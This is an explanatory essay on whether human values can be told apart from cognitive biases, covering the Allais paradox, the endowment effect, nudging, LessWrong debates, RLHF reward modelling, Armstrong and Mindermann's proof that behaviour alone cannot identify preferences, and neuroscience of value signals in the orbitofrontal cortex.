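# Are human values stable and separable from cognitive biases?

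## What it means to say that biases distort a person's values

Economists, psychologists and AI researchers often describe people as having values and pursuing them imperfectly. Values here are the things a person cares about for their own sake. A bias is a systematic influence on choice or judgement that counts as an error by some stated standard. The usual picture is that values come first and biases interfere between values and behaviour, so removing the errors would reveal the values. Much of welfare economics relies on this picture, as do policies that "nudge" people towards better choices by changing how options appear, and several methods engineers use to try to make AI systems act on what people want.

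The idea that biases distort a person's values works well in some cases. Competing energy suppliers sometimes sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, and when the tariffs are complicated many customers fail to pick the cheapest. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, so these customers appear to prefer the more expensive tariff, but nobody supposes that they value larger bills. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise the idea in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, but they accept that an economist may reasonably treat these purchases as mistakes.

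The picture combines two claims, that values are stable and that they are separable from biases, and either could be false while the other is true. The claim that a person's values are stable has weaker and stronger versions. Values may stay the same across contexts, such as different wordings of a question or times of day, over years or decades, or after the person thinks hard about them. A man who gives the same answer about God however a pollster phrases the question may still lose his faith at fifty, in which case his values were stable across contexts but not over time.

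Separability is the claim that a person's values and reasoning errors are distinct and can be told apart. They are separable in principle if there is a fact about which parts of the person's behaviour express values and which express errors. They are separable from data if an observer could recover that fact from what the person does or says. This is more demanding, because there could be a fact about someone's values that no amount of watching them would reveal. They are separable in practice if an actual method gets close enough to be useful with limited data and an imperfect model of human psychology.

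Values can be stable without being separable from biases, and separable without being stable. A person's values could change every decade and still be distinct from their errors on any given day, or they could never change and still be impossible to tell apart from errors.

### Expected utility and the Allais paradox

Calling a choice an error requires a standard. For choices with uncertain outcomes, the usual standard is expected utility theory. A utility function u gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome, and a person who conforms to the theory picks the gamble with the highest expected utility.

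The case for this rule rests on axioms, which are consistency rules for preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the first such treatment in 1947. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) sets out a later version, in which a person must rank all gambles without gaps or cycles, and the ranking must be continuous (roughly, a tiny change in probabilities never makes a preference jump). The remaining axiom, independence, requires that someone who prefers gamble p to gamble q also prefer a ticket that yields p with some probability and a third gamble r otherwise to the same ticket with q in place of p. Anyone who satisfies all the axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility for some u. The axioms put almost no limit on the shape of u, so a timid person and a bold one can both satisfy them.

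In May 1952 the American statistician Leonard Savage was in Paris to present his axioms for expected utility. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reports that the French economist Maurice Allais asked him over lunch to make two hypothetical choices. Savage later published a version of them in dollars, in which Situation 1 is a choice between Gambles 1 and 2, and Situation 2 is a choice between Gambles 3 and 4.

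| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 in the first situation and Gamble 4 in the second. Savage did too. For someone who maximises expected utility, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

u(500,000) > 0.10u(2,500,000) + 0.89u(500,000) + 0.01u(0),

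and subtracting 0.89u(500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11u(500,000) > 0.10u(2,500,000) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that

0.10u(2,500,000) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(500,000) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves

0.10u(2,500,000) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(500,000).

The two results contradict each other whatever values u takes, so no attitude to money would make the two choices consistent. Choosing Gambles 1 and 3 would have been consistent, and so would choosing Gambles 2 and 4. The theory gives no reason to favour either of these pairs over the other.

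### Savage corrects himself

Savage broke one of his own axioms, and in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he explained how he corrected this. He imagined a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets and arranged the prizes so that every gamble kept its original probabilities.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
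| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Within each situation, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks, so he set them aside. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4. Both situations therefore pose the same choice between a certain $500,000 and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He found that he preferred the certain $500,000, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote, "I have corrected an error", but admitted that his original choices still attracted him.

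This is the classic statement of the picture. Savage treated his taste as something he already had, his answer in Situation 2 as a mistake, and reasoning as the way to correct it. He saw that this was odd, granting that preferences, "being entirely subjective, cannot be in error", but adding that in a subtler sense they can be. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes this passage to introduce an experiment on whether people regard such choices as errors.

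The subtler sense is hard to pin down. Infante and colleagues point out that the question about the eleven tickets was a third choice, so by answering it Savage had only added to his set of conflicting preferences. He settled the conflict by trusting the new answer most. Someone more strongly drawn to Gamble 4 could have kept that preference and given up the one for Gamble 1, and would have satisfied the axioms just as well. More generally, if a person picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, at least one of these choices has to go for the person's preferences to be consistent, but Dietrich and colleagues observe that the cycle itself does not show which.

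Mongin credits Ole Hagen with a further, technical objection. Savage's layout puts the $2,500,000 prizes of Gambles 2 and 4 on the same ten tickets. Moving Gamble 4's prizes to tickets 91 to 100 leaves every probability unchanged, but removing the shared outcomes then no longer turns the two situations into the same choice. Savage's reply is that his axioms make the two layouts equivalent, so he may use whichever is convenient. That is fair within his axioms, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts them.

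Allais was such a person. Mongin shows from the conference record and Allais's own papers that he meant the two situations as an argument about what a rational person may choose, not as a demonstration that people reason badly. Allais held that a very prudent person can reasonably take a guaranteed fortune when one is on offer and just as reasonably go for the larger prize when both options are risky. His definition of rationality required a consistent ordering, using objective probabilities where they exist, and refusing a gamble when another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize and a better chance of reaching some. It did not require independence, so by that standard Savage's answers at lunch needed no correcting. Three decades later, the statistician Glenn Shafer raised a related doubt, arguing in *Savage Revisited* (1986) that Savage's case for his axioms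 as norms relies heavily on assumptions that experiments had since refuted.

### Which price is the mistake?

In Savage's case, the same man gave both answers and then chose between them. Researchers usually have less evidence. Infante and colleagues use as a leading example an experiment that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990. The experimenters randomly divided students into two groups. The choosers said, for each of a range of sums, whether they would rather have the money or a coffee mug. The sellers first received the mug as a gift and then said, for each of the same sums, whether they would sell it back. Every student could therefore leave with either the mug or the money, on the same terms. The median valuation of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers.

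The standard explanation is that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Sellers think about losing a mug, while choosers think about gaining one. Being told that you already own a mug, rather than that you can have one if you ask, seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so bias seems to be involved. If the sellers' dread of losing the mug is the error, the mug's true value to the students is nearer the choosers' median of $3.12. If the choosers failed to imagine what having the mug would be like, it is nearer the sellers' median of $7.12. The true value could also lie in between, or there may have been no fact about what the mug was worth to these students until somebody asked them. The two medians are compatible with all of these possibilities.

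This puzzle did not arise for the energy customers because their tariffs could be ranked independently, by the bills. There is no comparable way to rank a mug against five dollars, or one snack against another. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of day when someone chooses is no reason to eat differently next week, but it does not follow that an apple was the right choice and a Mars bar the wrong one.

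### From revealed preference to "as judged by themselves"

For much of the twentieth century, economists could avoid this question by following the convention of revealed preference, in which they infer a person's preferences directly from their choices. According to Mongin, Allais and his opponents both took this convention for granted. The derivation above also depends on it. Under this convention, people can be inconsistent, but no single choice can go against their preferences, because the choice is the evidence of those preferences.

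That became harder to maintain as psychologists catalogued the inconsistencies. Kahneman and Amos Tversky led this work, which became known as heuristics-and-biases research because it attributed the inconsistencies to mental shortcuts, or heuristics. Their 1979 paper on prospect theory, a rival account of how people choose between gambles, included choices like Allais's. They treated these choices as anomalies, not simply as unusual preferences, and wrote that a decision maker who notices such an anomaly will normally correct it. This is very close to Savage's view, though Dietrich and colleagues note that Kahneman and Tversky, unlike Savage, did not describe the reasoning that would lead to the correction.

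Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein took the idea into public policy with *Nudge* (2008). They proposed to make people "better off, as judged by themselves", and considered a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. A planner who follows this advice has to work out what each person would have chosen under those conditions. Infante and colleagues call this procedure preference purification, a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Savage found his own error and decided which answer to give up, whereas the planner must do both for other people, mostly from the outside.

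### The rationalist version

The same picture appears in the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, and on LessWrong, the online forum that grew out of his essays on human reasoning. In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* (2009) he defined instrumental rationality as "systematically achieving your values". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* similarly describes it as adopting suitable means to one's ends, and discusses the "Humean" thesis that practical rationality consists of nothing else. If that thesis is right, we can call the way people pursue their ends irrational, but not the ends themselves. A bias is then a flaw in how someone pursues their ends, and this view works only if we can tell which features of a person are ends.

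Yudkowsky's blog post *The Allais Paradox* (2008) treats the inconsistent pattern as a flaw in human psychology and tries to show that it costs money. In his version, people prefer a certain $24,000 to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but prefer a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. Suppose a game has a 34% chance of continuing after a die roll at noon. If it continues, the player gets $24,000 if a switch is set to A, or a 33/34 chance of $27,000 if it is set to B. The switch starts at A. Before noon, A offers a 34% chance of $24,000 and B offers a 33% chance of $27,000, so the player pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the game continues, A now offers a certain $24,000, so the player pays another penny to move it back. The switch is where it started and the player has lost two cents, which makes them what decision theorists call a money pump.

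Some readers were not persuaded by Yudkowsky's argument. One said that a player who foresaw the second payment would never make the first. Another said he would pay both pennies without regret, as he pays his insurance premiums. Several held that certainty has value in itself, and one of them added a term for that value to Yudkowsky's inequalities, which removed the contradiction.

Yudkowsky replied in two further posts. In *Allais Malaise* (2008) he stressed that neither choice is irrational on its own: someone who needs $24,000 for a lifesaving operation should take the safer option both times, and someone with a million dollars in the bank should take the larger prize both times. His better argument is in *Zut Allais!* (2008). Offered $400 for certain, or an 80% chance of $500 and a 20% chance of $300, people usually take the $400. Told to imagine that they are $500 richer and must either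 lose $100 for certain or face a 20% chance of losing $200, they usually gamble. The final sums and their probabilities are the same in both cases, so a person who valued certainty for its own sake would choose the certain option both times. This seems to rule out a plain taste for certainty. It leaves open whether a person might care, for its own sake, about not losing what they already have, which is the same question that came up with the coffee mugs.

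A few years later, *Terminal Bias* (2012), a LessWrong post, took up the general problem. Some members of the forum treated risk aversion as a terminal value, something a person values for its own sake. The post argued that it was plainly a bias, because avoiding the worst case is a simple rule of thumb that works well against clever opponents, evolution could easily have instilled it for that reason, and a better method now exists. It then applied the same argument to justice. The urge to punish resembles tit-for-tat, a successful strategy in repeated games, and if a two-month course could reliably turn a murderer into a good neighbour, insisting on prison would look like a mistake. The author accepted that conclusion too, but was reluctant to extend the argument to love, which also has an evolutionary history and for which game theory might supply a more efficient substitute.

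So if a causal history and a better tool for the same job were enough to turn a value into a bias, love would be a bias too. The post proposed giving up the sharp distinction between the two. Every drive a person has would count as a value to some degree, and "bias" would be a label for the minor ones that get in the way of the rest. One commenter replied that love had got in the way of his other values and set back his career somewhat, and that he did not regret it.

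Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "risk aversion". Commenters pointed out that in economics the term means only that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A person who takes a sure $1 billion over a 90% chance of $2 billion is risk averse in this sense and can satisfy every axiom of expected utility. In the pattern that Allais found, by contrast, people give certainty extra weight in a way that no utility function for money can reproduce. This distinction shows that ordinary caution need not be a bias, but it does not help with justice or love, where no axiom separates the value from the bias.

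### How value learning writes the picture down

Yudkowsky also proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Most technical work has instead started from what people do. Value learning is the study of how an AI system could infer what people value, so that programmers don't have to specify it. Researchers represent these values as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is, much like Savage's u. The planner is the process, biases included, that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. Separability from data then means that an observer who sees only the behaviour can work out the reward function.

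Inverse reinforcement learning attempts exactly that. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. The inverse problem starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Any solution needs an assumption about the planner. It will not do to assume that people always choose what is best for them, since a single slip would then count as proof of a strange desire. A common substitute is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people pick better options more often but not always. For two options A and B with rewards rA and rB, the probability of choosing A is

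P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta(rA − rB))).

Beta measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. When A is better by one unit of reward, a person with a beta of 1 chooses it 73% of the time and a person with a beta of 3 chooses it 95%. At a beta of 0, the person chooses A half the time. These probabilities depend only on the product of beta and the reward gap, so a gap of three units at a beta of 1 also gives 95%. An observer who sees only these choices therefore cannot tell a careful person with a mild preference from a careless person with a strong one.

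Much chatbot training relies on a formula of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's responses and mark the one they prefer. Engineers fit a reward function to these comparisons, commonly with the formula above, and then train the model to produce responses that score highly.

The formula allows only for random errors. These average out over enough comparisons, and the option people choose more often receives the higher reward. Biases of the kind Kahneman and Tversky studied push many people in the same direction, so they do not average out. If the model were fitted to the coffee-mug sellers as a group, it would assign the mug the same reward as about $7.12, the price at which half of them would sell and half would keep the mug. If it were fitted to the choosers, the figure would be about $3.12. Recruiting more students to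 either group would only make that group's figure more precise.

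## Proofs about what behaviour alone can reveal

The Boltzmann-rational model is crude, and a better model of human error might let us infer more from the students' choices about the mug. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone, in any quantity, fits every possible reward function. To infer a person's values, an observer therefore has to assume something about how those values lead to behaviour.

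### Four explanations of the same cake

Suppose someone eats cake, not fruit, every evening. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer already knows the person's policy, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation, so watching longer would teach the observer nothing new. The observer doesn't know the reward function R, which here ranges from −1 to 1, or the planner p. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R), the policy that the planner produces from R, is the person's own policy, meaning that someone with that planner and those values would do exactly what this person does.

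At least four pairs are compatible with eating cake every evening. Each implies some advice for a friend who stocks the fridge.

| | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner | Predicted behaviour | Advice to the friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Take the option with the highest reward | Cake every evening | Buy cake |
| Fruit-valuer who gives in to temptation | 0 | 1 | Take the option with the highest reward, but take cake if it is within reach in the evening | Cake every evening | Buy fruit and no cake |
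| Perfect anti-optimiser | −1 | 0 | Take the option with the lowest reward | Cake every evening | Buy fruit, and distrust all the person's other choices too |
| Person with no values | 0 | 0 | Take cake, whatever the rewards | Cake every evening | Buy anything |

Observing more evenings, however many, cannot show which of these explanations is right. The fruit-valuer and the anti-optimiser both need fruit, but the fruit-valuer has only one weakness, while the anti-optimiser has also chosen wrongly in everything else, including work and friends.

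Watching the person in other situations does not help either. If they eat fruit at lunch, the rational explanation becomes that they like fruit at noon and cake at night, and the perverse explanation becomes that they dislike both at those times. Other ambiguities in value learning are less serious. For instance, doubling every reward leaves the best choice unchanged, and an observer can resolve some uncertainty about a perfectly rational agent by watching it in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity arises because the agent may not be rational, and it can remain no matter how many environments the observer sees.

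Their first theorem generalises the example by showing that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. A reward function that rewards only stubbed toes is therefore compatible with anyone's behaviour, including the cake-eater's. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial and connect the result to David Hume's argument that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is.

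### How far wrong the friend can go

A cautious friend might look for a policy that works tolerably well whichever explanation is true. The regret of a policy is the difference between the most reward that any policy could earn and the reward that this one earns:

regret(π, R) = best possible total under R − total that π earns under R.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who studied agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. Whatever policy the friend follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible across all policies and reward functions.

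A short argument shows why. Let D be the largest possible regret, and let R be a reward function for which it occurs, so the best and worst totals under R differ by D. If the friend's policy earns a total in the lower half of that range, its regret under R is at least D/2. If its total is in the upper half, reversing the sign of every reward swaps the best and worst policies, so its regret under −R is at least D/2. The person's behaviour is compatible with both R and −R, so the friend cannot rule either out.

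In the cake example, suppose the person eats whatever the friend buys. An evening of cake is worth 1 to a cake-lover and −1 to a fruit-valuer, and an evening of fruit is worth the reverse. If the friend always buys cake, a fruit-valuer loses 2 every evening compared with the best policy, and a cake-lover loses as much if the friend always buys fruit. If the friend alternates, either person loses an average of 1 an evening, which is half the maximum. No other policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

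A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, thought that this part added little to Everitt's theorem and that the paper's main contribution was its argument about simplicity.

### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph, and scientists prefer the simpler ones. An observer could likewise look for the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. By this measure the anti-optimiser is very simple, even though it looks contrived.

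Take any compatible pair, however sensible. Applying its planner to its reward function produces the person's policy, and "apply p to R" is a very short instruction. A program for the pair is therefore almost a program for the policy as well:

complexity of the policy ≤ complexity of (p, R) + a small constant.

Now start from a program for the policy. A few more lines are enough to build any of these pairs:

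- a planner that ignores rewards and returns the policy, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. In the cake example, they are the person with no values, the rational cake-lover and the anti-optimiser. Each is only slightly more complex than the policy, which is itself at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair, so all three are close to the simplest possible explanation. The rational cake-lover is absurd because they must want everything they do, even mistakes such as mislaying their keys.

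The fruit-valuer who gives in to temptation is not on the list, and also has a double with exactly the opposite values who behaves identically in every situation. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then proceeds as p would. Given −R, −p reverses the signs back and returns p(R), so (−p, −R) is compatible whenever (p, R) is. Describing the double takes only two extra minus signs, so even if the sensible explanation were the simplest of all, one that reversed all the person's values would be nearly as simple.

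Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not count against the explanation that the person has no values, because a planner that ignores rewards runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring a simple planner, or a simple reward function, fails because each degenerate pair has one or the other. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude these three pairs, but would still allow hybrids, such as a person who is perfectly rational on some occasions and has no values on the rest.

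### What Armstrong and Mindermann prove and what they conjecture

Complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of human behaviour is written "0" and every other explanation is enormously long. Complexities measured in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. The theorems therefore apply to "reasonable" languages, in which the constructions above add at most c to a program's length. A pair counts as among the simplest if its complexity is within c of the minimum.

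The size of c matters because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability. A gap of only 10 bits makes one explanation about 1,000 times as probable as another. The same NeurIPS reviewer complained that an earlier draft gave no upper bound on the constant. Minus signs and a search for the highest number take few bits to write in any ordinary language, so the result is not empty, but explanations that are about equally simple can still differ widely in probability.

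The theorems also do not establish whether the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. They point out that a full account of human bias contains a great deal of detail, such as why an irrelevant number has a larger effect on what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. This does not show much by itself, because the policy contains the same detail. Their better argument is that the policy does not determine which parts of the behaviour are biases. Americans and Indians have explained the same actions in systematically different ways, people disagree about whether Allais's pattern is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Anyone who separates a person's values from their errors is therefore adding information that the behaviour did not contain. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people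 have looked for a simple rule for making this separation for thousands of years without finding one, which they accept is only suggestive.

The conjecture could be false, because the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might simulate how the person decides. If one part of that process stores goals and another pursues them, the program already contains something like the sensible pair. Somebody would still have to label the parts, and the sensible pair could be simpler than the degenerate ones by at most c. So if c is small, simplicity would not become a reliable guide just because the conjecture was false.

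Two accounts of a person's values can make identical predictions, but an AI system that acted on one might do very different things from a system that acted on the other. Armstrong's blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where it is usually harmless for two theories to make the same predictions. His example is a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute the angel theory without also refuting general relativity, but an engineer would get the same answers from either.

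Data and simplicity alone cannot decide between the competing explanations of a person's behaviour. That also requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a premise about what the person values or what counts as rational that can't be learned by observing behaviour. An example is "People who eat cake at night and regret it in the morning are making a mistake at night." Later work on value learning accepts this point. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the theorem and concludes that any method using only behaviour must rely on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to it.

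### How economists identify a mistaken bet

Economists who estimate preferences from choices face the same ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two fields and finds that both use the formula behind the Boltzmann-rational model. Value-learning researchers usually treat the randomness in the formula as error. Economists assume that people always choose what is best for them, and that their choices look random because their tastes fluctuate in ways the observer cannot see. The same probabilities can therefore describe an error-prone person with fixed tastes or a person who makes no errors but has changeable tastes.

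*Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) uses the example of a woman betting on coin flips to show what it takes to identify a mistake. After three heads in a row, she chooses a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. After three tails, she likewise gives up money to bet on heads. When she has seen no flips, she takes whichever bet pays more overall. She seems to believe in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

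Her bets reveal this belief only if she cares about the money and not about which side of the coin she backs. A woman who enjoyed backing tails after a run of heads would bet the same way without making a mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin think it would be silly to attribute such a taste to her, and almost everyone will agree, but her bets don't show that she lacks it.

If we grant the assumption, we can learn more about her. Suppose that after three heads she prefers a bet that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. If she thinks that tails is due, she is giving up a piece of fruit to make oranges the likelier prize, so she must like oranges more than apples. Without the gambler's fallacy, her choice would be very hard to interpret. In Kőszegi and Rabin's terms, her behaviour reveals such preferences but does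 not implement them.

The method works because a coin has objective odds to compare her beliefs with. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, extend it to people's mistakes about what they will want, where the assumptions are harder to agree on. They suggest that hungry people correctly judge what food is worth to a hungry person, but make mistakes when they choose for a time when they will be full. But they add that with impulsive consumption, people may judge better when they don't feel the impulse. In the cake example, the hunger assumption supports the evening choice and the impulse assumption supports the morning regret.

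They give an example where this matters a great deal. A pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would commit to that now if she could. When labour comes, she asks for the anaesthetic. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice is the one to respect, or she may have known what she wanted and been unable to carry it through, in which case it would have been better to hold her to her earlier choice. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that economists can look for other behaviour that the two theories predict differently. This can decide between two theories already proposed, but it cannot justify leaving out all the others.

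Even if people never made mistakes, we would need further assumptions to infer from their choices what makes them happiest. A perfectly rational person might be happiest with only apples in the house, less happy eating candy when both are there, and least happy resisting the candy. They would eat candy whenever both were there, yet be better off if a friend bought none. The friend could let them decide what to buy, but someone who hates admitting to weakness might ask for candy every time. Kőszegi and Rabin give the extreme example of a woman who always chooses cake over a painful death but would be happiest if death were unavoidable. Her choices can never refute this, because death is avoidable whenever she has a choice. Common sense rules it out, and Kőszegi and Rabin argue that economists rely on common sense here whether they admit it or not.

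### Unlimited data and computing power

The theorems allow for every logically possible planner, including ones that no human could have. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, argues that even data about real people would not be enough to identify the right planner. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find a reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He thinks that even this version is wide open.

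Christiano's argument starts from how engineers normally improve a model, which is by making its predictions more accurate. A perfectly accurate model of a person only allows an AI system to imitate them, including eating the cake. To do better than the person, the system has to know which parts of their behaviour to leave out. Accuracy can't settle this, because a model that treats eating the cake as a mistake can predict as well as one that treats it as a goal. Improving on the person therefore depends mostly on the account of human error, and Christiano doubts that this would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. If someone did find a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, he would expect it to be something like reproductive success, which people don't want an AI system to pursue on their behalf.

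Christiano accepts that simple assumptions about error are good enough in narrow domains where people behave fairly rationally, such as driving from one place to another. The largest published application of reward inference that Rawat and Rust know of is also in driving. Google Maps inferred a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%. Christiano doubts that the same approach could work for designing a city or running a company.

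*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker assumption about rationality, that people are still learning to act well. It assumes either that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero over time or that their behaviour approaches the Boltzmann-rational model. In each setting, the paper proves guarantees for some ways of inferring the learner's preferences and shows that other guarantees are impossible. Both assumptions let people choose badly for a while, and the second lets them go on making random errors, but neither lets them favour the worse option for ever. Under either assumption, someone who kept eating cake every evening would therefore be inferred to want it.

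### Asking people and relying on common sense

Asking the cake-eater what they value wouldn't settle the question by itself, because a policy covers everything a person does, including what they say. If they say "I wish I ate more fruit", temptation seems the most likely explanation for the cake. But the cake-lover might say it to be polite, the anti-optimiser might say it because they hate saying it, and the person with no values might just make the sounds. To treat the remark as evidence, the friend has to assume that people usually know what they value and report it honestly. This is often a good assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that they are partly blind to their own biases.

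A more ambitious reply, which Armstrong discusses in another post, *Normative assumptions*, is that people interpret each other successfully all the time. For example, almost everyone agrees that anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a person's estimate, is a bias rather than a value. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that did not come from observation. If researchers could find a minimal set of these assumptions, an AI system could use them too.

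This would work best where people agree, and they agree much more about anchoring than about Allais's gambles or the urge to punish. It would also mean relying on the shared assumptions to rule out some alarming conclusions, because those conclusions can fit a person's behaviour perfectly. A commenter on Armstrong's post about angels imagined an AI system that watches someone drink coffee and infers that they would rather not drink it but cannot wake up without it. By similar reasoning, the system could infer that people who avoid heroin really want it, because after trying it they would behave as if they did.

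### Looking for values inside the head

Two people who behave identically may still reach their decisions differently. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker in which Alice has a very strong hand, Bob plays as if his is stronger, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, yet either could explain her call. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which goal she had. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. A reader of the code would still have to trust that the variables meant what their names suggested, and the neurons in a human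 brain have no such labels.

Some neuroscientists believe they have found the brain's equivalent of a reward function. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) studied the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just behind the eyes, in monkeys choosing between juices. According to Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers* (2006), a population of neurons there assigns values to different goods on a common scale, which would allow an animal to compare apples with oranges. *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007) reported that this representation stays the same when the alternatives change. Such a signal would be a good candidate for a stable value that exists separately from the process of choosing.

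Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally computes such values. In an earlier experiment on monkeys, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. They think most later findings also show responses that depend on the alternatives. Such responses look more like a record of which option is preferred than a measure of what each is worth. Some neurons in the region become more active as value rises, others become less active, and most show no relationship with value. Because a typical experiment has only a few options, neurons that merely identify the options could produce the same pattern by chance.

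They also describe how an animal could choose well without representing the value of its options. In some reinforcement learning algorithms, a component called the actor learns only how strongly to favour each action. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes the third action, which is one of the best, but we can't tell from these strengths that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first. This actor resembles the person with no values in the cake example, except that past rewards shaped its habits.

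Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value on a common scale, they should respond to two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together much as they respond to one offer of 0.2 ml, even if the animal has never seen that combination. The response should also stay the same when experimenters make an option more popular without making it more valuable, for example by drawing attention to it. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tested the first prediction. They report that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex does change when experimenters shift preferences without changing value.

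Experiments that interfere with the region, which Barack (2025) reviews in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, give mixed evidence about whether it represents values. Electrical stimulation while a monkey considers one option biases the monkey towards the other, as if the stimulation had disrupted a value. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, traced one such effect to the comparison of values rather than to the values themselves. However, monkeys with damage to the region can still learn which objects bring rewards, which should be difficult if the region stores the objects' values. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that switching off one part of the region leaves economic choices intact. The main rival theory is that the region represents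 the structure of the task an animal is doing, but monkeys with extensive damage to it have also performed normally on a task that seemed to require such a representation. Barack describes the debate as ongoing, and some researchers now combine the two theories.

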